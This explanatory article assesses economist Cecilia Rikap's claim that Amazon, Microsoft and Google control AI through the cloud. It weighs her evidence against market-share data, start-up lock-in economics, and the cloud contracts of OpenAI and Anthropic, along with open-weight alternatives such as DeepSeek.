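# Cecilia Rikap on cloud computing and the control of AI

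## What does Rikap mean by the power of the cloud?

Cecilia Rikap is an economist at University College London who studies how large companies turn knowledge and data into power over other organisations. She argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control artificial intelligence because they own the cloud, meaning the data centres and online services through which others build, sell and use it. In her view, this control extends to organisations the three companies do not own, including start-ups, universities and governments.

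Rikap heads research at the university's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose and holds a research post at CONICET, Argentina's national research council. Her earlier books include *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* and, with the economist B.A.K. Lundvall, *The Digital Innovation Race*. She turned to the cloud in 2022. In *Big Tech*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, she worried that companies were renting technology they could neither inspect nor learn from. Her 2024 report for the think tank Common Wealth, *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, extended the argument to AI and added venture capital, academic research and open-source software to the means of control. Her book *The Rulers* (August 2026) sets out the argument most fully. Its publisher, Verso, says it draws on 112 interviews at the world's largest firms and on data about venture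 capital, acquisitions, open source, AI conferences and patents. In *Big Tech and the rise of intellectual monopolies*, a review of *The Rulers*, Christiaens notes that most recent books on the subject deal with the power of technology companies over workers, consumers or governments. Rikap focuses mainly on their power over other companies and over the production of knowledge.

### A supermarket where nobody takes the goods home

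The cloud is computing that a customer uses over the internet instead of running it on its own machines. In an interview with the Green European Journal, *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), Rikap explains it through Netflix. Viewers see one app, but it depends on thousands of digital services and millions of lines of code. Even a company as large as Netflix doesn't write all of that code, because ready-made software already exists for the repetitive parts. Companies used to buy such software from software firms, paying more for something closer to their needs. Now they rent it in the cloud, which Rikap compares to a supermarket for digital technologies. Unlike supermarket shoppers, she argues, cloud customers never take the product home. The code stays on the provider's machines and works only while the customer is connected. In 2022, Rikap reported that Netflix had said it relied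 on Amazon's cloud and could not easily switch to another, although Amazon runs a competing video service.

Her Common Wealth report sorts cloud services into four kinds. Infrastructure means storage and processing power, which customers pay for by use. Platforms are tools, such as databases and analytics, that programmers use to build and run their own applications. Software means finished programs, such as one that turns text into speech. Data means access to ready collections of images, text or other records. By November 2023, the data marketplace of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud, offered more than 3,500 of these collections from over 300 suppliers.

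These services earn money in different ways. A provider that wants to rent out twice as much processing power needs roughly twice as many machines, with the buildings and electricity to run them. Infrastructure therefore ties up capital, and Rikap likens the income from it to a landowner's rent. A program is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to supply to each additional customer, and the same is true of a dataset or a platform's code. Customers pay for a program because the owner keeps the code to itself, and the price has little to do with the cost of supplying it.

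The cheap services also help to sell the expensive one, computing power, because anyone who rents a program in the cloud must also rent the computing power to run it. Outside companies write part of the software and supply much of the data. They pay the cloud's owner a fee on each sale, while the owner keeps the whole return on the computing, so the owner can afford to give some software away.

Two parts of Rikap's account need qualifying for AI. Copying a large AI model costs next to nothing, but every answer it produces uses processor time, so an AI service never becomes as cheap to supply as an ordinary program. Rikap also writes that AI algorithms improve the more customers use them, but this normally happens only when a model's owner collects data from that use and trains the model again, which depends on contracts and the owner's choices.

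### From intellectual rent to control beyond ownership

Rikap starts from the familiar economic idea that a company that innovates earns extra profit until its rivals adopt the innovation or overtake it. She calls this profit an intellectual rent. An intellectual monopoly is a company that makes this rent last. Secrecy and patents keep others out, and a company at the frontier is best placed to make the next advance. In *Capitalism as Usual?*, an article in the *New Left Review*, Rikap (2023) adds that the United States extended intellectual property protection to software from the 1980s, and that an international treaty, TRIPS, spread the stricter rules abroad from the mid-1990s. Meanwhile, American competition policy came to focus more narrowly on consumer welfare, which suits companies that give their products away.

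The second, more contentious half of her definition is that an intellectual monopoly grows by turning knowledge and data it produced with many others into its own assets. Her best-documented case is Microsoft between 2012 and 2021. Its staff published 15,170 scientific papers, 88 per cent of them with co-authors from 4,516 other organisations. Over the same years Microsoft held 35,233 patents and co-owned 518 of them, about 1.5 per cent. Rikap divides the first percentage by the second to get a "knowledge appropriation indicator" of roughly 60.

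The numbers show that Microsoft does its research with others but holds its patents alone. Still, the indicator supports less than Rikap claims. Papers and patents are different populations, and the calculation doesn't link any given patent to a co-authored paper, so it cannot show how many of Microsoft's exclusive patents rest on joint work. She also doesn't give the same ratio for other large companies, so a reader cannot tell whether 60 is unusual.

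Rikap then turns to control beyond ownership, by which she means steering what another organisation does, and taking part of its profit, without owning it. Hotel franchising is her simplest example. The franchisor owns the brand and the business methods, imposes them on hotels that belong to other people, and takes a share of their revenue. She finds the same structure in the AWS marketplace, where independent companies sell software to Amazon's cloud customers. Amazon sets the rules for their prices, caps yearly increases and reviews each change, which takes one to three months. *Knowledge predators* (2026), a review of the book in Critical Takes, contrasts this with IBM's older method of seeking to dominate its industry by bringing research in-house. The cloud companies leave much of the inventing to what the reviewer, quoting Rikap, calls a "turbulent and subordinated periphery".

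The word "control" covers two situations here. Sellers on the AWS marketplace follow Amazon's instructions, while customers that rent Amazon's computing depend on Amazon, which doesn't by itself mean that Amazon decides what they make. Siemens, the German industrial group, is a customer. It led Europe in AI patents, according to Rikap's 2022 article, but AWS took over part of the development of MindSphere, Siemens's cloud platform for data from its machines, a year after the launch. Siemens lost some technical independence, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google may become its rivals in medical technology. The case does not show Amazon deciding what Siemens should produce. Rikap has good evidence that Amazon directs marketplace sellers, but her evidence on large customers mostly shows that leaving would be hard.

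### Why Nvidia is not a ruler

Many companies, including Coca-Cola and Unilever, are intellectual monopolies in this sense. Rikap explains why she singles out three of them by distinguishing a chokepoint from a panopticon. A chokepoint is control of one market or input that others cannot do without. A panopticon was originally a prison design in which one guard could watch every cell. Rikap uses the term for a position from which a company can monitor the information that passes through a whole network, and so plan what the others in it do.

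Nvidia designs the most advanced AI chips and is worth more on the stock market than any other company. Rikap told the Green European Journal that Nvidia has a chokepoint, and so does TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips. But she argues that their power is limited to semiconductors, and that the chips end up in the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google anyway. Unilever has a panopticon because it sells dozens of brands across the supermarket and learns from all of them, but this panopticon covers a limited part of the economy. Only the three cloud companies combine several chokepoints with the largest panopticon in Western capitalism.

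Google's chips support Rikap's view of Nvidia, at least in part, because they let a cloud owner get around the chokepoint and then enter Nvidia's market. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share of all the AI computing power sold since 2022 at around 25 per cent, and about three quarters of that share runs on chips Google designed itself. By October 2026 Google was selling customers complete systems built on those chips, as Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*.

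Amazon and Microsoft, two of the three "rulers", are in a weaker position because they still rely predominantly on Nvidia, which they cannot easily replace. Nvidia is also backing data centres outside the three clouds. Rikap rightly takes this as a sign of how much the cloud matters, but it equally suggests that a company with a profitable enough chokepoint can buy its way towards a panopticon. Chokepoints and panopticons seem less different in kind than her vocabulary implies.

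In 2022 Rikap wrote that a cloud's owner can watch a customer's use of storage and processing power grow, see which AI services the customer rents, and so identify promising businesses early. This information is commercially valuable, but collecting it is much less than monitoring all the information in a network, since usage figures don't reveal a customer's code or files. Her example of copying is Elastic, whose search software became popular on AWS before Amazon offered its own version. But Elastic's software was open source at the time, so Amazon could read the code and judge its popularity without any privileged view from the cloud. Rikap also writes that Amazon displaced Elastic from the market, although Elastic stayed in business afterwards. The case is better evidence of a marketplace owner's power over sellers than of a panopticon.

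### What a market share measures

In both 2022 and 2024, Rikap put the three clouds' (AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) combined share of the world market at about 65 per cent. A Jacobin review of the book, *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy*, repeats the figure alongside her much larger claim that the three can control "nearly every organization and nation reliant on AI".

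The latest count is slightly lower, at 61 per cent. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reported data from the market analysts Synergy Research Group for the third quarter of 2026, which showed AWS with 26 per cent, Microsoft with 19 and Google with 16. The combined share has barely moved in years. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 61 per cent in late 2023, 62 a year later and 63 in late 2025. The market itself grew from $68 billion a quarter to $168 billion in three years, and holding about three fifths of a market that more than doubled is a sign of strength. The three companies do compete with one another, though, since Amazon lost three points in the last year and Google gained three.

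The choice between 61 and 65 per cent depends on what one counts. Synergy's total covers infrastructure, platforms and private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer. In the public cloud alone, the three had 67 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026). Neither figure includes finished software or data, the two services from which Rikap expects the purest intellectual rents. The shares therefore best measure the renting out of computing infrastructure and are weak evidence about the intellectual rents that give her theory its name.

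The market figures are also a poor measure of AI computing. Most cloud spending pays for ordinary work such as storing files and running websites. When Google trains its own Gemini models on its own machines, no customer pays, so the figures leave that computing out. They can also count the same machines twice. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, entered Synergy's ranking of cloud providers in 2026 with a 2 per cent share. But it gets most of its computing from Google and Amazon, according to data on chip owners from the research group Epoch AI.

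Epoch AI has a more direct measure. It adds up the leading AI chips that companies have bought, converted to a common unit, the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. By that count, five companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, so the figure includes two companies besides Rikap's three, and Meta had no public cloud of its own when she wrote her report. The data also miss some chips. Still, ownership of AI computing became more concentrated while the three clouds' share of general spending barely changed. This trend supports her argument better than the figure she usually cites.

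A company can own chips without deciding what others do with them. Epoch AI points out that Google divides its computing among its own AI laboratory, other internal uses and paying customers. It also estimates that the leading developers, including the laboratories inside Google and Meta, together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest therefore serves purposes other than building and running the best-known models.

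### Still capitalism?

Yanis Varoufakis, the economist and former Greek finance minister, argues that a system in which a few companies can charge rent to most of the others is no longer capitalism. In *Big Tech are the new Soviets*, Varoufakis (2025) writes that "a new type of capital is killing markets, capitalism's habitat". He calls this new type cloud capital and the resulting order technofeudalism. In his account, ordinary capitalists still profit from their workers, but they pay the owners of cloud capital for access to customers, much as vassals paid a lord for the use of land.

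Rikap does not mention him in her *New Left Review* article. She responds to an earlier round of the dispute, between the economist Cédric Durand, who saw a feudal logic in digital rents, and the writer Evgeny Morozov, who thought capitalism was behaving as it always had. She does not fully agree with either. She argues that companies still exploit labour, that rents have always been part of capitalism, and that subordinate firms still accumulate capital for themselves as well as for the monopolist. In her view, the change is that a company can now plan production and draw profit far beyond the property it legally owns.

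Rikap also calls the intellectual monopolist a "proactive rentier", which makes her disagreement with Varoufakis testable. A feudal lord could neglect his estate for a generation and still collect rent, but Microsoft, she argues, would lose its position if it stopped spending on research and data centres. The race for AI chips since she wrote fits her description much better than his. It fits less well with her point that Microsoft held cash and short-term investments equal to 95 per cent of a year's revenue in 2020, money that she said could have gone into investment. Hoarding is hard to see in a cloud market that has doubled in two years. She also expected this form of capitalism to bring stagnation in the wider economy, because customers who rent sealed technology cannot learn from it and improve it. Growth in cloud spending does not test that prediction, because it does not measure whether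 customers are learning.

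## How do AI start-ups come to depend on the three clouds?

A young AI company seldom has the money for its own data centre, so it rents computing from a cloud provider. Rikap accepts that many start-ups exist only because they can rent, but in her Common Wealth report she objects that they are "born as endless rent payers". She traces their dependence through a series of choices that each make sense for the start-up at the time, from taking free credits to selling through the provider's marketplace.

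### From free credits to a monthly bill

Cloud credits are vouchers that a company can spend only on one provider's services. Rikap compares them to venture capital for a fixed purpose, because they steer new firms towards the provider's software and AI models. Providers also make some tools free for a limited time. In 2023, AWS did this with ten machine-learning services, for between a month and a year. It also ran start-up competitions with credits as prizes.

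Credits cover the provider's databases and AI models as well as computing power, so a start-up has little reason to build its own. Rival clouds sell similar tools, but with different commands and settings, so the more software a start-up writes around one provider's tools, the more it must rewrite if it moves. Once the credits run out, the start-up has to pay for the services it uses.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can trap a company. A provider gives a start-up $100,000 in credits, which last a year. The provider spends 40 cents to supply each dollar of services at list price, so the credits cost it $40,000. After that year the start-up pays $20,000 a month. The provider keeps $12,000 of this after costs and recovers the $40,000 in less than four months.

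Now a rival cloud offers the same services for 15 per cent less, which would save the start-up $3,000 a month, or $72,000 over the two years it plans ahead. But each month of building on the first provider's tools adds $12,000 to the cost of moving. After six months, moving would cost $72,000 and cancel out the saving, while the start-up is still using free credits and has not yet received a bill. By the end of the year, moving would cost $144,000, and the rival would have to charge 30 per cent less to win the customer.

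In general, leaving pays only if the monthly bill, multiplied by the discount elsewhere and the number of months the company plans ahead, exceeds the cost of moving. A large customer saves more from the same discount, while its rewriting costs need not rise in proportion. This may be one reason Rikap thinks large companies can look for alternatives and start-ups cannot. The start-up in the example can still leave if the rival also offers $100,000 in credits, because moving is then worth $172,000 and pays again.

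Rikap writes that credits cost the providers very little, which is true of software and idle machines but not of AI chips in short supply. If another customer would have paid $100,000 for the same hours on those chips, the credit costs the provider $100,000. Other customers were willing to pay in 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, linked $5 billion of short-term computing to Anthropic's slide from a quarterly profit into a loss.

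### How often do customers leave?

An investigation of the cloud market that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority completed in July 2025 found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider in a year. The authority blamed technical differences between the clouds and the fees for moving data out. All three companies had dropped those fees in 2024 for customers that leave altogether, so rewriting software is probably the larger obstacle now.

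The finding supports Rikap on the cost of leaving, but the regulator studied cloud customers in general rather than AI start-ups, and some customers stay because they are satisfied. The regulator also examined discounts for customers who commit to spending a minimum amount, and did not find that they harmed competition. The largest AI developers have signed similar commitments.

### Selling in the provider's marketplace

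A start-up that builds on a cloud can also sell there to customers who already have an account with the provider. In January 2023 Rikap counted 6,783 registered partners on the AWS marketplace, and 2,374 companies that offered just one service on AWS. She argues that most sellers depend on the cloud companies for all their turnover. Her count cannot establish this, because a company with one AWS listing may sell the same product on its own website or through another cloud. Barracuda Networks, a security company with 49 products on the marketplace in 2023, was in business long before the marketplace opened.

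Rikap also puts Amazon's fee at 30 per cent of each sale. AWS's published fees have been lower since January 2024, at 3 per cent for publicly listed data and software that runs as an online service, and 20 per cent for software that buyers install on machines they rent from AWS. Sellers of AI models may pay more than 3 per cent. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026) relays a Reuters estimate that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar that Anthropic earned through their clouds in 2025, or $351 million. That is about half the rate Rikap gives. Amazon's power to approve sellers' price changes is better evidence of control than its fee.

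### What a provider learns from its customers

Rikap expects the clouds' AI models to improve as customers use them. The contracts for the services that most AI start-ups now build on generally prevent this, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google promise in their standard terms not to train their generative models on business customers' prompts and data without permission. AWS has had a different rule for some older tools, including its facial recognition service, Rekognition. It may use a customer's material to improve these tools unless the customer opts out, so Rikap's claim holds for them by default.

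She also writes that credits let the providers spot successful projects and then buy or copy them. The Siemens case from her 2022 article is weak evidence of copying. AWS announced a service for collecting data from factory machines in 2018, the year Siemens brought MindSphere to Amazon's cloud, but the timing doesn't show that Amazon used Siemens's code or data. General Electric was already selling a similar platform, so Amazon did not need inside knowledge of Siemens to see the opportunity. Siemens later offered MindSphere on Microsoft's cloud too.

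In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to supply information about their partnerships, including non-public documents. FTC staff found in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) that the cloud companies gained access to information about their partners' models, development methods, finances and customers. The staff warned that a cloud company might use this information to build competing products, but they presented this as a risk to watch and did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. The access came from partnership agreements, which start-ups that only rent servers do not sign.

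### Does an investor control a start-up?

Rikap studied these investments using Crunchbase, a database of start-up funding. She took the AI companies that raised venture capital between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and February 2024, identified the top five investors in each, and mapped the 150 most connected investors as a network. Google ranked third by number of companies funded, behind Techstars and Y Combinator, two programmes for very young companies. Microsoft ranked tenth. Rikap adds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023.

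At least one technology giant appeared in every cluster of her network except those for healthcare, and she concludes that these companies control most AI start-ups. Her data do not support so strong a conclusion, because the giants in her network include Samsung, SAP and Tencent, and a giant's presence in a cluster does not show how much influence it has over any one start-up there. The money was also much more concentrated than the number of investments suggests. Microsoft's $10 billion commitment to OpenAI would make up more than half of the $18 billion (two-thirds of $27 billion) if the total includes it in full.

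An investor may also have no vote. Anthropic's business partners hold most of a class of non-voting stock, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. The founders together have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. Zinner (2026) noted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon to 12 per cent of the company and Google to 14.99 per cent, although each investor can waive its own limit.

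Rikap argues that control doesn't require ownership, so these facts do not refute her. But the evidence of control has to come from contracts, and the FTC staff found some there. Some contracts gave the cloud company exclusive rights, a right to be consulted or a way to gain influence through board seats. The developers also had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". Rikap had described the same arrangement a year earlier.

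Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in an agency press release that such partnerships can create lock-in. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, agreed with only part of the FTC's report (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Lawyers at the firm Troutman thought the report's significance was uncertain under the new administration (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

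### OpenAI's changing terms with Microsoft

Rikap opens her report with OpenAI, which she calls a Microsoft "satellite". Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, partly as credits for its cloud, Azure, where OpenAI trained and ran its models. In return, Microsoft got privileged access to the models. Rikap writes that Microsoft later added $2 billion and pushed OpenAI to stop developing more advanced models and build an application on an existing one, which became ChatGPT. Microsoft then committed another $10 billion. Its agreement with OpenAI also kept the start-up from offering ChatGPT on other clouds.

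In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any staff who wanted to follow, and within days he was back in his post. Rikap thinks the episode made Microsoft's control plain. But it suggests a more limited power, because Microsoft did not prevent the dismissal. Microsoft made the board's decision very hard to sustain by offering OpenAI's staff jobs with the computing they needed.

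Rikap writes that Microsoft owned 49 per cent of OpenAI, but Microsoft had actually bought a right to a share of the profits of OpenAI's commercial subsidiary. It received an ownership stake, of about 27 per cent, when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. OpenAI also promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. In April 2026 the two companies agreed that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud.

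"Satellite" is therefore a poor description of OpenAI today. Microsoft has given up exclusivity, so OpenAI can buy computing from Microsoft's competitors and sell through them. But Microsoft has also gained a very large guaranteed customer, because OpenAI has committed to spend many times more on Azure than the total Microsoft had invested in it by early 2025, which the FTC staff put at $13.75 billion.

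### Anthropic's three suppliers

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before the sale, it had to disclose its contracts with suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the contracts' minimum amounts from the 2 November version of the filing. Zinner described the terms for ending each contract.

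| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After such a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it has not delivered |

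Anthropic owes these sums even if it does not use the capacity. Kahn (2026) observed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers have no such obligation. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI is also much easier to leave than its contracts with Rikap's three companies. Anthropic may spend up to $120.5 billion under that agreement, but after an initial period in early 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice.

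Anthropic also relies on the three clouds to sell its models. Amazon and Google handled 47 per cent of its sales in 2025, up from 11 per cent in 2023. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reported that 48 per cent of sales came through its cloud providers in the first nine months of 2026. At the end of 2025, 60 per cent of the money customers owed Anthropic was due through Amazon and Google. Anthropic warned investors that cloud providers can see its prices and terms, which might influence how much computing they allocate to it and how hard they promote its models.

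Financing from the cloud suppliers reinforces this dependence. Amazon has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. Google has offered it up to $20 billion, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in agreements with other computing suppliers. A reviewer of *The Rulers* in Critical Takes' *Newsletter No 26* (2026) connected the book's argument to Anthropic's dependence on companies that provide its computing, market its products and compete with it.

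### Can developers bargain?

The same contracts also support a different reading, in which the clouds compete for AI developers and the developers benefit. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst argued that Anthropic had more room for error than a smaller laboratory because it had deliberately spread its computing across several suppliers. Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three clouds come to $276.2 billion, or about 31 per cent of the $895.4 billion in computing and infrastructure it has agreed to buy, so no single cloud can cut it off from all computing.

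Amazon needs Anthropic too. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's minimum equals about 19 per cent of the value of all the services that AWS customers have contracted for but not yet received. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reported that in one quarter of 2026 Amazon booked more income from its investment in Anthropic than from advertising. Much of this kind of income is a rise in the value of the shares, not cash, but Amazon would still lose heavily if Anthropic failed.

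Long commitments have paid off for Anthropic so far. Its computing and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, and 55 per cent of revenue a year later. Zinner reported that the company attributes the change to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had reserved in advance. If demand falls, those fixed payments will take up a larger share of its revenue.

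Anthropic's bargaining position was strongest before it signed its cloud contracts. The three clouds had reason to compete for one of the world's largest buyers of computing, and Anthropic could accept offers from all of them. Now it cannot reduce the minimum payments in those contracts if another supplier becomes cheaper, and the Amazon contract lasts until 2036. Most start-ups cannot negotiate like this. A company with a bill of $20,000 a month takes the standard terms. Its best chance to bargain comes while rival clouds are still offering it credits and it has little software that it would need to replace.

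## Can an AI developer get around the three clouds?

A developer that plays Amazon, Microsoft and Google off against one another still rents from at least one of them. To avoid all three, it needs other ways to train, run and sell its models. Training a model takes thousands of AI chips for weeks or months, and running it takes chips for as long as people use it. Selling it means reaching companies that often already keep their data and software in one of the three clouds. Rikap tends to treat these jobs as one, but developers have found some of them much easier than others to move off the three clouds.

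### Why companies give software away

A developer can start from code or models that others have released for free. In her 2024 Common Wealth report, Rikap expects little from this. Open-source software, which anyone may read, change and reuse, grew out of a revolt against companies such as Microsoft and IBM. Its strictest licences, known as copyleft, require whatever people build on free code to be free as well. Other licences dropped that condition, so companies could charge for products that contained free code. The largest technology companies then switched from opposing open source to promoting it.

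Rikap thinks companies that give away software gain in several ways. Outsiders improve the code without pay. In 2018, 41 per cent of the people contributing to TensorFlow, Google's library for building AI models, did not work for Google. Free software can also become a standard, so programmers write code that fits the owner's other products. The owner can also sell products and services that go with the free software. Google lets phone makers use its Android operating system for free, but it negotiated for them to pre-install Google Play, its app shop, where it takes a fee on each sale.

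TensorFlow lost its lead when most AI researchers moved to PyTorch, a rival library that Meta had released and that it handed to the non-profit Linux Foundation in 2022. Android has lasted better because Google owns the app store as well as the free software. A free release seems to give a company lasting control only if the company also owns something users cannot easily replace. Rikap argues that in AI this is the cloud.

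Her main AI example is Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Anyone can download their trained parameters, although Meta doesn't release the training data and requires companies with more than 700 million users to get a separate licence. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that outside developers give Meta early feedback for free, and that Meta risks little because it doesn't sell access to its models. Rikap adds that Meta has no public cloud, so it depends on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud "to make Llama work". That is true for customers who rent computing from those three clouds, but Meta trains Llama in its own data centres, and anyone with suitable machines can run it without them.

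By June 2026 Meta had pulled back from open source, Newcomer reported, and start-ups around the world were instead building on Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi.

### DeepSeek, trained in China and rented in America

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's at a fraction of the price. Mok recounts in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on 27 January. ICLE's *DeepSeek Shows There’s No AI Monopoly* took the episode as evidence that dominance in AI is more fragile than regulators had believed.

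By contrast, Rikap argued in *L'irruption de DeepSeek, ou la nécessité de repenser la souveraineté numérique* that cheap training threatened Nvidia, which makes its money selling chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google mainly sell the cloud services that others use to build, run and buy models, so a cheaper model that more people use would bring them more business. She developed the argument in a June 2025 briefing, *Heads I Win, Tails I Win*. According to the summary on Common Wealth's *AI & Tech* page, competition in the global AI market favours the American companies that dominate the cloud.

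Her account of the technology is less reliable. She attributes R1's low cost to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models this way, but DeepSeek's paper describes training R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from automatic grades. DeepSeek then used distillation to make smaller models from R1. Rikap also gives $5.6 million as the cost of the last phase of training, but that was the cost of V3, the earlier model from which DeepSeek built R1.

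As Rikap expected, AWS and Microsoft were both offering R1 by February 2025, and so were Tencent and Huawei in China, according to Tech Wire Asia (2025). They had good reason to offer it. R1 is free to download but expensive to run, so most companies would rather rent the hardware than buy it. The model has 671 billion parameters and needs about one byte of memory for each, or about 671 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a company needs at least nine of them just to load the model.

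DeepSeek's R1 also attracts cloud providers because they keep everything the customer pays, Victor wrote in *Eyeing Higher Margins, AWS and Other Cloud Providers Embrace DeepSeek*. DeepSeek charges nothing for the model's weights, whereas most of the price of a closed model sold through a cloud goes to its developer.

Whether this makes the cloud better off depends on what the customer used before. Suppose a company spends $100 a month on a closed model through a cloud. The cloud keeps $16 as its fee, and the developer spends $50 of the rest on renting that cloud's chips, so the cloud takes in $66. If the company then switches to an open-weight model that does the same work for $25, the cloud keeps all $25 but takes in $41 less than before. The company would have to use the model 2.6 times as much to make up the difference. If the company had instead been buying directly from a developer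 that runs its models on another supplier's machines, the cloud would have been earning nothing from it, so the whole $25 would be a gain.

IEEE ComSoc's *Cheap Chinese AI Models* (2026) presents the same switch as an unappreciated threat to the big American clouds. The example shows how both sides can be right about different customers. But while chips are scarce, a cloud can rent the freed machines to someone else, so cheap models would hurt it mainly when it had idle machines.

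Rikap also predicted that distrust of China would make companies and governments unlikely to use DeepSeek for their own data. For companies, this prediction has held up poorly when applied to Chinese models in general. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, described growing adoption, and IEEE ComSoc reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was switching to save money. Security worries did deter the telephone company AT&T, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Newsquawk's *US companies are increasingly adopting open-weight Chinese AI models*. The same report listed Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds among the places that had deployed the models. A customer that runs a Chinese model on an American server does not have to send its data to China, so the clouds earned money by removing much of the obstacle Rikap expected.

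But there are other hosts. The network company Cloudflare has deployed Chinese models too, and Fortune (2026) named Groq and Fireworks, two smaller companies that run open-weight models for a fee. Such a host needs chips and competent engineers, but not the developer's permission.

Some users see little loss of quality in the free models. IEEE ComSoc quoted one American who found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 "snappier" than Anthropic's higher-priced Claude Fable, though this is only one person's impression.

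### Owning the computing

A developer can also build its own data centres. According to the caption to Jacobin's review of *The Rulers*, most companies and states that tried to bypass the three clouds gave up because of the cost and the risk of falling behind. The exceptions include xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which opened a data centre in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia chips and doubled it within months, and Meta, which is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing.

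Meta pays for its data centres with advertising revenue, and Musk could raise billions on his name before xAI had much revenue. Even Meta is not self-sufficient, since in 2025 it agreed to rent $14.2 billion of computing from CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips. Keeping up has also become much more expensive. Four technology giants planned to spend more than $740 billion in 2026, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). Owning the computing is therefore an option for a few very rich companies, but not for the start-up with a bill of $20,000 a month.

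xAI, now part of SpaceX, has gone a step further and rents computing to a competitor. Anthropic had become its biggest customer by October 2026, as Parekh (2026), in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia. ARD #196*, noted. This bears out Rikap's view that power in AI lies with whoever rents out the machines, but it weakens her claim that only three companies are in that position.

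China has the most complete alternative. Alibaba and Huawei each have a growing cloud business, their own models and their own chips, according to Fierce Network's *China’s cloud and AI giants build a parallel tech universe*. The chips are the weak point, because in 2025 they did not yet match Nvidia's, according to the German research institute MERICS. Fortune attributed Chinese developers' release of open weights to a shortage of chips. Open weights let overseas clouds run the models for foreign users, which made the models known abroad at little cost to the developers.

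Rikap's reply in *The Rulers*, as Critical Takes summarises it, is that China's digital ecosystem still relies heavily on copying American technology. In August 2026 she added, in Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government*, that a world split between American and Chinese technology giants would leave everyone else just as subordinate. That may be so, but it implies that Chinese companies have got around the three clouds at home. Alibaba has also begun to behave as Rikap says cloud owners do. The Korean outlet Digital Today reported that it gives away many of its models but offers its most advanced ones only through its own cloud and chatbot.

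### Renting from someone else

Most developers cannot build at that scale, but they can rent from suppliers other than the big three. In her essay on DeepSeek, Rikap wrote that it was becoming "impossible" for Western start-ups such as OpenAI, Anthropic and France's Mistral to operate outside the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A few months later OpenAI signed a contract to buy $300 billion of computing from the software company Oracle over about five years, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Moon of Alabama's *A.I. Valuations Reach La La Land* (2025). The machines would need 4.5 gigawatts of power, about as much as four million homes use.

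By November 2025 OpenAI had also promised $250 billion to Microsoft, $38 billion to Amazon and $22.4 billion to CoreWeave. Oracle and CoreWeave accounted for about 53 per cent of the $610 billion OpenAI had promised these four suppliers. The contracts run for different periods and much of the capacity did not exist yet, so this share reflects OpenAI's plans more than the computing it used at the time.

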